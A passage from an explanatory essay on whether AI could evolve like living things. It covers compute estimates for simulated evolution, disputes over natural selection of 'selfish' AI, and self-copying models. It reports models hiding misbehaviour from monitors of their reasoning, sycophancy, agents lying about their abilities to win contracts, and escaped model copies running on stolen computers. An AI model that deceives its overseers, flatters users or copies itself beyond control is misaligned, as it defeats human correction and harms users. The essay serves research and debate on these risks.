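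Another obstacle for large models is the time and computing needed to train a copy. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, train a newly built copy of itself on samples of its own text. After about two days on a rented professional processor, the copy reproduced the genome almost perfectly but had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. He estimates that making 100 better copies, each with about two thirds of its parent's knowledge, would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. A large company could do this much faster, and costs will fall, so the obstacle is partly money.

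Someone also has to write the first genome. Five of nine leading models wrote one when asked, as did two freely downloadable models. The smallest of these has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. At present, the models that can write a replicator are all far too large to reproduce by teaching with little compute.

Hintze's results are less reassuring about small programs. He thinks someone could already breed a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. It could do damage without being anywhere near strong AI. He also describes a method for large models, which he did not test. A model copies its weights exactly, then trains the copy a little further on a collection of text that it inherits and changes. This would avoid the cost of training from scratch and the damage from random changes to the weights. Hintze knows of nobody who has tried it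 in full.

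## The computation that blind evolution would need

Hintze's small replicators learned to catch falling blocks in little more than an hour, whereas natural selection took most of a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain. Some people who expect strong AI are encouraged that a process without a plan produced human intelligence, and they reason that engineers with computers should manage it too. Sceptics answer that evolution had a whole planet to experiment on, and that no computer could repeat so much trial and error.

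### If evolution could do it

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered long before engineers did.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe two ways people could match evolution. First, engineers might find their own solution. The argument for this is that a problem cannot be extremely hard if a blind process solved it. But this assumes that engineers are good at finding solutions, and someone confident enough of that doesn't need evolution as evidence. Second, engineers could run evolution again inside a computer, which wouldn't require them to understand intelligence but would need an enormous amount of computing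 power.

### Two estimates

Shulman and Bostrom start their count with the first nervous systems. They leave out the earlier evolution of cells because computers run on electricity and engineers don't have to reinvent metabolism. In simulated evolution, testing each creature usually costs more than producing it, so they count neurons instead of animals:

1. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons.
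2. Other animals raise the total to perhaps 10^25. Humans hardly matter, since all the people alive before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.
3. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations (additions or multiplications) with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic one. The most detailed models cost thousands of times more, while models that treat neurons in groups cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.
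4. To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer has to work a billion times faster than nature.

The estimate is 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would add 15 powers of ten and only just reach the bottom of the range. Even a century is probably too short, because the inputs listed above put the low end at about 10^34.

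Ajeya Cotra made the other well-known estimate at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she compared the computation needed to train a transformative AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation for evolution. She assumes that our average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such ancestors were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 operations per second, or 10^41 operations over a billion years (roughly 10^16 seconds).

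Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is in operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a year at 10^34 operations per second is 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's figure. A year at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range is 3 × 10^51 operations. Most of the difference between the two yearly totals exists because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail a simulation has to copy.

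Cotra did not expect anyone to need 10^41 operations. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of her method but defends it as a way to set limits on the date. Another of her anchors, the computation that one brain performs while a person grows up, is much smaller, at about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for 30 years).

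### Twenty years or a century

The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 operations, well above the anchor for a single lifetime. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times that estimate. If training runs grow fivefold every year, roughly their recent pace, they will reach the evolution anchor in about 20 years. Companies may already have done bigger runs without publishing the figures, but a tenfold error in the starting point would change the 20-year figure by less than a year and a half.

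The growth rate matters far more, and fivefold growth cannot continue for 20 years. At the rate that Shulman and Bostrom used, computers become about 1,100 times more powerful per dollar in that time. Larger budgets or longer runs would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly 200 billion. A run that costs $100 million today would cost $18 quintillion, more than 100,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only as fast as hardware improves, about 1.4 times a year at that rate.

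Evolution produced intelligence inefficiently because it was not directed at intelligence, so a more efficient search can also shrink the gap. Shulman and Bostrom mention that immune systems and parasites kept evolving in response to each other, which used up selection without raising intelligence. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. A bigger brain needs more food and matures later, so selection may work against it in a dangerous environment, where animals die before they benefit from learning. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies and give simulated creatures a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. The Avida experiments, where programs evolved a difficult function only if simpler ones also earned rewards, suggest that such a series would help a great deal.

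Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save. They wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Starting from 10^41 operations and a run of 5 × 10^26, the wait would be:

| Saving | Operations needed | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2× a year | Years at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 20 | 48 | 96 |
| 5 powers of ten | 10^36 | 13 | 31 | 62 |
| 10 powers of ten | 10^31 | 6 | 14 | 29 |
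| 25 powers of ten | 10^16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is hard to believe, since a laptop that does a trillion operations per second would finish the computation in under three hours. But cutting the computation by 15 powers of ten would be enough for existing computers to evolve intelligence, and nobody has shown that such a cut is impossible. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the reduction would be large enough.

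Sempere thinks evolution may need more computation than Cotra estimates, because Cotra counts only what happened inside brains. The animals would also need a simulated environment, and simulating every molecule of the natural one would be hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom considered using robots in the real world instead, but important stages of evolution might then take millions of years. They expected a simple artificial world, designed to reward reasoning, to work better than a copy of nature. Their view is plausible, since programs have learned board games in worlds that consist only of a board and rules, but nobody knows whether general intelligence can evolve in such a simple world.

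### The planet where it happened

Both estimates also assume that intelligence did not evolve on Earth by a fluke. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, everyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence is at best weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

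Philosophers disagree about how weak it is. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers of your kind. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour theories that imply more such observers exist. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so self-sampling makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Self-indication also multiplies the odds of tails by 100, because tails creates 100 times as many people, so heads and tails are equally likely.

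Under self-sampling, our existence is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all observers come from planets where it did, however rare those planets are. Self-indication multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10^1000, because easy evolution produces that many times more observers like us. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh such a factor. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion almost without looking at the world. An argument about AI should not depend on self-indication, which also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided one gives that idea a nonzero prior probability.

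Without self-indication, one has to look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. The selection effect guarantees only that every step needed for human intelligence happened once, in our own line of descent, so abilities that evolved more than once can provide such evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses now have large brains and good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants developed similar abilities separately. *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2025) argues that complex brains evolved independently in vertebrates, in the group that includes octopuses, and in the group that includes insects.

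So getting from a worm's intelligence to a crow's was probably not extremely hard. Getting from a crow's to a person's could be, since that happened only once. Or perhaps it is easy, but the first species to do it leaves no room for others. In slides on the subject, Shulman adds that the worm's nervous system may, by luck, have had a design that was easy to extend.

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps it needed. Suppose human intelligence required *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. Among planets where intelligence does evolve, the share where it appears as early as it did here is therefore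 about (4.5/5.6)^*n*. This is about 80% for one hard step, 20% for seven, and 1% for twenty. If there had been dozens of hard steps, intelligence would very probably have appeared closer to the end of Earth's habitable period.

Using the same model, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But even a single step could be arbitrarily improbable. If Earth was lucky even once, an engineer might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success. Cotra's 10^41 is therefore an upper limit only if intelligence did not evolve through such luck.

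### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

AI companies avoid most of the computation that evolution would need by training models on what people have written and done. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that this shortcut fails too. According to the Dutch magazine Computable's summary of the claim, there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level intelligence through machine learning.

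The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples from a distribution *D* of situations and the ways in which people behave in them. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that does slightly better than chance at picking a behaviour that a person might show:

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *n* is the length of its description, |*B*| is the number of possible behaviours, and |*B*ₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*. If a person might show any of 3 behaviours out of 100, a random choice will be one of those 3 in 3% of cases, and a program that scores 4% could be good enough. The margin *ε* may be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

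A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable by comparing it with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that it is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

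1. Suppose a fast learning method exists for Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
4. Repeat this often enough to make mistakes rare. The method now solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the method cannot exist.

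Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the mind is a kind of computation and that a program for it may run quickly, but they argue that finding that program is impossible. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in easy tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

If the proof were sound, it would be the strongest argument that strong AI is not near. The argument would still be incomplete, because strong AI only has to be as capable as people, not behave like them. A chess program, for example, can win every game with moves that no person would play.

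### The structure of real data

A more basic fault in the proof is that *D* changes its meaning, as Guerzhoy (2024) observes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *D* stands for human behaviour at the start, but in step 2 it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including ones unlike any human behaviour. A learning method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on the strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore shown only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

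Guerzhoy shows the flaw in this reasoning by applying it to the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of human behaviour. The reasoning would imply that no computer can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even imply that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Real data are easier to learn from because they have structure. Neighbouring parts of a photograph usually belong to the same object, and a person playing chess makes only legal moves. Certain neural networks learn pictures quickly because their design suits this structure, an advantage researchers call an inductive bias. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no feasible method has a bias that suits it. Guerzhoy thinks the obstacles to this are fundamental. He does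 not claim to have proved the opposite, and perhaps nobody will ever find a good enough bias for strong AI.

His objection is convincing, and it means that experiments are needed to test the claimed impossibility. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also finds that many arguments against language models, including LeCun's about world models, come down to the claim that a model cannot learn something from a feasible amount of data. Experiments can test these claims too, since better models can refute them and repeated failure can support them.

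### Brains evolved all the same

Van Rooij and colleagues do not discuss how brains evolved in the body of their paper. Their theorem doesn't cover evolution, because natural selection kept whatever survived rather than whatever best matched samples of human behaviour. But they also describe building human-like AI as a search through a space of possibilities. They say that no feasible method can succeed at this search, although evolution was also a search and it found human minds.

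Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human language, then either P = NP or the appearance of humans was an exponentially unlikely event that we observe only because of a selection effect. P = NP would mean that a huge class of seemingly intractable problems has fast solutions. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt this common view than believe that humans appeared by such luck.

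Nobody has shown that producing human language is intractable, and the flaw in the proof leaves no special reason to think it is. Intractability also describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, whereas evolution had to succeed only once, with brains of a particular size. It could have done that with a huge but finite amount of computation, such as Cotra's 10^41 operations.

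### Starting from a trained model

The argument from computation rules out one route to strong AI for the foreseeable future, which is blind selection that starts with something as simple as Tierra's ancestor and repeats the evolution of the brain. No self-copying program could get enough computing power from the internet to do this. A company that tried would have to find a way to avoid nearly all of evolution's wasted computation, which would mean designing the process, so the selection would no longer be blind.

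Evolution that starts from a trained model needs much less computation, because the developer has already done most of the search, and biological evolution had already produced the brains of the people who wrote the training text. Suppose a population contains 1,000 copies of a model with 100 billion weights, and each copy uses 10^20 operations in its lifetime, enough to read or write about 500 million fragments of text. After 100 generations, the whole population has used 10^25 operations, or 2% of the largest published training run. A rich company could run this today, and so could a group of escaped copies if they controlled enough stolen computers.

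Such a population might not become more intelligent. Tierra's programs mostly got smaller, and copies of a language model might also do best by needing less computation to run. Their descendants could still be far more capable than anything in Tierra, because they would start with the original model's abilities and selection would only have to change how they used those abilities.

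## Whether market competition breeds selfish AI

Selection can act on trained models long before any of them escapes, because companies and their customers already decide which models get copied and which disappear. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the American research group Center for AI Safety, thinks this selection is dangerous on its own. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he predicts that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense, even if no developer wants that.

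### Hendrycks's argument

His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition keeps people from choosing the safer systems, so natural selection may come to dominate AI development.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the known exceptions would not protect people from AI.
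4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An animal's information is its genes, and an AI system's is whatever later systems inherit from it, such as weights, code or design. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then readier to mate. This counts as selfish even though the lions know nothing about genes. The definition is so broad that an AI system often counts as selfish just for taking over a task and leaving people jobless.

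Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and households want different things from them. He says heredity requires only that each version resemble earlier ones, so imitating a successful rival is enough. Both useful systems and systems that only seem useful spread, which counts as reproduction. He also imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other built into a company's daily operations. The owner is more likely to keep the second.

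Competition matters because safety puts a company at a disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will generally do better. Companies also check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake the checks look like a waste of money. Hendrycks adds that the makers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could inspect its rules. Later systems learned for themselves, and developers accepted understanding them less because the systems performed better. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish.

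Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks reviews the reasons. Animals return favours, but a far more capable AI would gain little from people's favours. Animals also help relatives, but AI systems are much more closely related to one another than to us. Groups of cooperators can beat other groups, but a group made up only of AIs would probably do better without human members. He also considers whether intelligence might make AI moral. For that to protect people, AI systems would have to be able to discover moral truths through reason, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the systems would have to act on them. Much of this applies only once AI no longer needs people, who at present supply its chips, electricity and money.

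Hendrycks proposes several countermeasures and finds a weakness in each:

- Developers could train an AI to consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote. This would not rule out deception, because an AI can behave well only while someone is testing it, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests.
- A separate module could act as an artificial conscience and block harmful actions, while other tools inspect the network for hidden plans. The network may be too complicated to inspect.
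- AI systems could form an alliance that restrains any member seeking too much power. They might instead join forces against people.
- Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation, and agree on limits with one another.

He hopes several imperfect measures together will do what none can do alone. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder to remove bad systems.

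### How Darwinian is AI development?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry, who distinguished two meanings of "goal", and Simon Friederich, of the University of Groningen, answered Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. The conditions are minimum requirements, and processes that meet them can differ greatly.

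To describe the differences, they borrow an idea from a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely each one resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately parents are copied. Another is whether small changes have small effects on success, and a third is how far success depends on an individual's own features and not on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they reproduce but don't mutate. Boudry and Friederich discuss several dimensions on which AI differs from the textbook case:

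| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly engineers' ideas, with some trial and error |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

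They consider the last row the most important because, in their view, it shows Hendrycks using "natural selection" in two senses. They think he shows that AI undergoes natural selection in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness from what blind selection does to wild animals.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He thinks the line between natural and artificial selection matters little here, because companies choose whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore holds that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", whoever makes the decisions. He is right that a choice made under pressure may not reflect what the chooser wants, but pressure alone doesn't determine which traits spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that competitive pressure can exist even where nothing can adapt, so it is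 not the same as selection pressure. Hendrycks still has to show that selfish systems are the ones that win customers.

### Dogs, house cats and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich propose domestic animals as a better comparison, although biologists have since disputed the comparison. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, as they do with dogs. Breeders have long killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from having puppies, and most breeds are now friendly. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. An animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control.

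By this standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. That doesn't make it safe, because people bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed an AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeder wants. Breeders also don't need to understand how a plant or animal works. Farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although a new variety occasionally turned out to be poisonous.

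Even well-intentioned breeding has limits. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry's popular version of the argument in Human Progress, acknowledges that dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives at the slaughterhouse. Thousands of years of breeding have not removed their instinct for self-preservation, and Boudry wants AI systems to have no trace of it. Developers may have an easier job than dog breeders, who started with wolves. But they don't start from scratch either, because language models learn from the writing of people who have that instinct.

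Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without breeders supervising them, varied, and competed for computers and money over many generations. They call this a grave danger, which could begin by accident or because someone set up such a contest on purpose. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people neglect Darwinian selection, because it is a proven way to produce aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

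They don't think AI would undergo blind selection just because people had lost control of it. A superintelligent AI could plan its own successors, and they see no reason why it would leave this to chance. That would still be blind selection as defined here, but a planner with foresight need not favour the traits that evolution favours in animals, or the traits that people want.

### Selection against correction

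A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the breeder. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have an unwanted trait, and each of them leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that each of the others leaves. The next generation has 120 copies with the trait and 900 without it, so the trait's share rises from 10% to 11.8%.

Now let developers train the trait out of 30% of the carriers' copies. They correct 36 of the 120, which leaves 84 carriers among 1,020 models, or 8.2%. If *p* is the trait's share and *c* is the fraction of copies that developers correct, the share in the next generation is

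*p*′ = 1.2(1 − *c*)*p* / (1 + 0.2*p*)

When *c* is above one sixth, 1.2(1 − *c*) is less than 1, and the trait dies out in time however common it was. When *c* is smaller, the share settles at 1 − 6*c*:

| Copies corrected | Share after one generation | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 40% |
| 15% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 30% | 8.2% | 0% |

The larger the trait's advantage, the larger the share of copies developers must correct. If models with the trait left twice as many copies as other models, developers would have to correct more than half of those copies.

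If nobody can detect the trait, it reaches half of all models after about 12 generations and 90% after 24. If tests detect only some carriers, the results can improve while the trait becomes more common. Suppose that one carrier in ten has a form of the trait that no test finds, and developers correct 30% of the copies with the ordinary form. After 14 generations, the ordinary form has fallen from 9% of models to 0.6%, and the test results have improved every time. But the hidden form has grown from 1% to 10.5%, so the trait's total share has risen from 10% to about 11%.

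Developers must also want to correct what they find. If tests catch 30% of the carriers' copies but developers fix only half of those, because fixing them reduces sales, then *c* is 15% and the trait stays at 10% indefinitely.

The two sides can agree on the formula and on Lewontin's conditions and still expect opposite outcomes. Boudry and Friederich assume that *c* will usually be large enough, as it is for dogs that bite. Hendrycks expects it to be too small, because selfish systems will hide their selfishness and competing companies will have reasons not to look for it.

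Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar threshold in a much fuller model. In their model, helping people uses resources that an AI system could have used to copy itself. But systems that share weights and computers can all fail together, and they then depend on people to restore them. If people mostly restore the helpful ones, selection can favour helpfulness. If people's accuracy in telling helpful systems from the rest falls below a threshold, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even if AI cannot recover without people. And if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, selection stops favouring helpfulness even when people judge perfectly. This supports Boudry and Friederich for as long as AI depends on people, and Hendrycks after that.

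### Can people see the trait?

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had begun using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Customers in a trial had liked the new version, and the company had no test for flattery before release. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

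For a few days, selection for approval worked much as Hendrycks describes. Then developers corrected every copy, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. OpenAI also started measuring the problem. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies on a test designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. A trait that people can recognise and measure seems fairly easy to remove, at least in part.

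However, the public noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was so crude. Lower scores are weaker evidence about traits a model could hide during a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it, which is the hidden form of the trait in the calculation above.

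Boudry and Friederich admit that an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives. But they reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it should prove. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without anyone noticing and breeding against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates scheming from nothing. It is less reassuring if training occasionally produces a little deception by accident, because selection can start with only a few deceptive models. Baker's models hid what they were doing without needing a lasting wish to survive.

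### Do buyers want it removed?

Boudry and Friederich's best evidence about markets comes from aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and a disaster can ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under competition. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but he credits regulators. Boudry and Friederich mention regulation as well, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will resemble aviation.

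They acknowledge two differences between AI and reactors. AI has far more uses, so regulators cannot list every way it might fail, and engineers understand it less well. They reply that a system with many uses will also face many different tests and safety rules, none of which obviously favours a drive to dominate. This reply is plausible for a drive to dominate, but less so for milder traits that customers enjoy.

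Flattery is one such trait. When OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that people would grow attached to charming AI systems and protest against their removal. GPT-4o did nothing to arrange its own return, but Hendrycks's definition of selfishness doesn't require that.

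*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) finds the same tendency to flatter reassuring. It argues that because people select AI for being useful to them, AI becomes submissive and flattering, the opposite of selfish or dominant. The danger it sees is that AI will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. Both sides can therefore say they expected flattery. Hendrycks calls it selfish because it spreads the model at the user's expense, while his critics use the word only for something that puts its own survival first. Evidence of flattery supports his claim in his sense of the word, but it gives little support to the prediction that AI will want to rule.

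Experiments show that a market can easily select for traits nobody asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents the same model and slightly different instructions. In every round, each agent did a calculation with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of money. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units; in the other, mistakes were free but each fragment of text an agent wrote cost 1 unit. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and a language model created their replacements by rewriting the instructions of successful agents.

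After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% where mistakes cost money, but had fallen from 37% to 10% where only text did, because agents that wrote out less of their working were cheaper to run and made more errors. The agents were not told the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this. Accuracy did not fall in a third version, where agents were removed at random, so the rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop.

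The experiment partly supports both sides. Competition alone produced the unwanted trait, and did so quickly, because copying a page of instructions takes far less work than training a new model. But the market that penalized mistakes produced accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would predict. A real customer would also notice that nine sums in ten were wrong and stop paying. The result is more worrying for qualities that are harder to check than arithmetic.

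Competition can reward dishonesty. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a study in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and they won more contracts by doing so. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite El and Zou (2025), who trained models to win over simulated audiences. They reported that models that gained 7.5% more engagement on social media posted 188.6% more disinformation, and models that sold 6.3% more goods used 14% more deceptive marketing. These audiences could not sue anyone or complain to a regulator, so the figures show the effect of selecting for approval without those checks.

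Even buyers who dislike a trait may not pay to check for it. Suppose that a thorough inspection of a model costs 100 and is worth 10 to each of 50 customers. Together they would gain 500, but no single customer has a reason to pay 100 for a benefit of 10. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, when everyone shares the benefits of careful selection equally, selection favours people who leave the work to others, and helpful behaviour by AI declines too. Regulators or developers can pay for the inspection instead, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra and then gave up the model's planned release.

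The comparison with aviation is weakest where the buyer benefits from a harmful trait and someone else suffers. Airline passengers want safe planes because they fly on them. A company whose agent wins contracts by lying has no such reason to remove the trait, even if it knows about the lying. The lying harms its competitors and their customers, and unless they can detect it and punish the company, the company will keep copying the agent.

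## The dispute of 2026 over evolvable AI

A company that keeps copying a dishonest agent is still choosing what to copy. In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher warned in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that AI may soon evolve without anyone choosing what gets copied. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Eörs Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist, and Luc Steels founded the AI laboratory at a Brussels university. They criticised Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI with domestic animals. Boudry answered in an essay that Quillette published in May, then condensed it into a commentary for PNAS. The three replied there in July, and he answered them on his own website.

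### What evolvable AI is

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* defines its subject as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. This covers much more than a model's weights. People who download a free model often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives the model a new skill. Others copy the popular adapters, alter them or merge several into one. The original model stays the same, but the adapters vary, resemble the ones they came from and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.

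Müller and colleagues describe two settings for such evolution. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, which is blind selection, systems compete in an open environment and the ones that spread best become common. The second worries them more, because blind selection produced parasites and cheats even among Tierra's tiny programs. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they concede that self-improving systems still run in sealed environments and that no known agent can fully replicate itself. They still claim that research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, although people choose its tests.

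They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things. A bacterium can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from a distant relative instead of waiting for the right mutation, and an AI system could borrow public code in the same way. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a further step they have in mind, in which a language model works out what ability it needs to survive and then finds code that provides it. This step supports their warning about speed but weakens their comparison with animals, because a system that plans its own changes may not end up with an animal's drives.

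### Danger without great intelligence

Müller and colleagues think AI could become dangerous before it is as clever as people, whereas most warnings concern systems at least that clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a virus that manipulates the mammals it infects despite having no intelligence. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues suggest that the ability to keep evolving greater complexity may be a more critical milestone than human-level AI, which they call an arbitrary threshold. *Robot Evolution* had already argued that evolving robots with only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

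Rabies shows that a replicator can do harm without intelligence, but it doesn't show that a harmful program could appear soon. The virus's ancestors infected animals for a very long time, and selection kept the variants that affected a mammal's brain in ways that helped the virus spread. A new self-copying program has no such history. A language model has a partial substitute, because it is trained on human writing, which contains a great deal about what people want, fear and believe.

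Harm doesn't require hostility either. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life by releasing oxygen. Müller and colleagues argue that AI and people also depend on the same resources, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later take what people need to survive. That could take a long time. A program that spread through hijacked computers would slow them down and run up electricity bills long before it threatened anyone's food, so people would have a chance to notice. But if danger doesn't depend on intelligence, showing that strong AI is decades away doesn't show that evolving AI will be harmless until then.

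### A major transition in evolution

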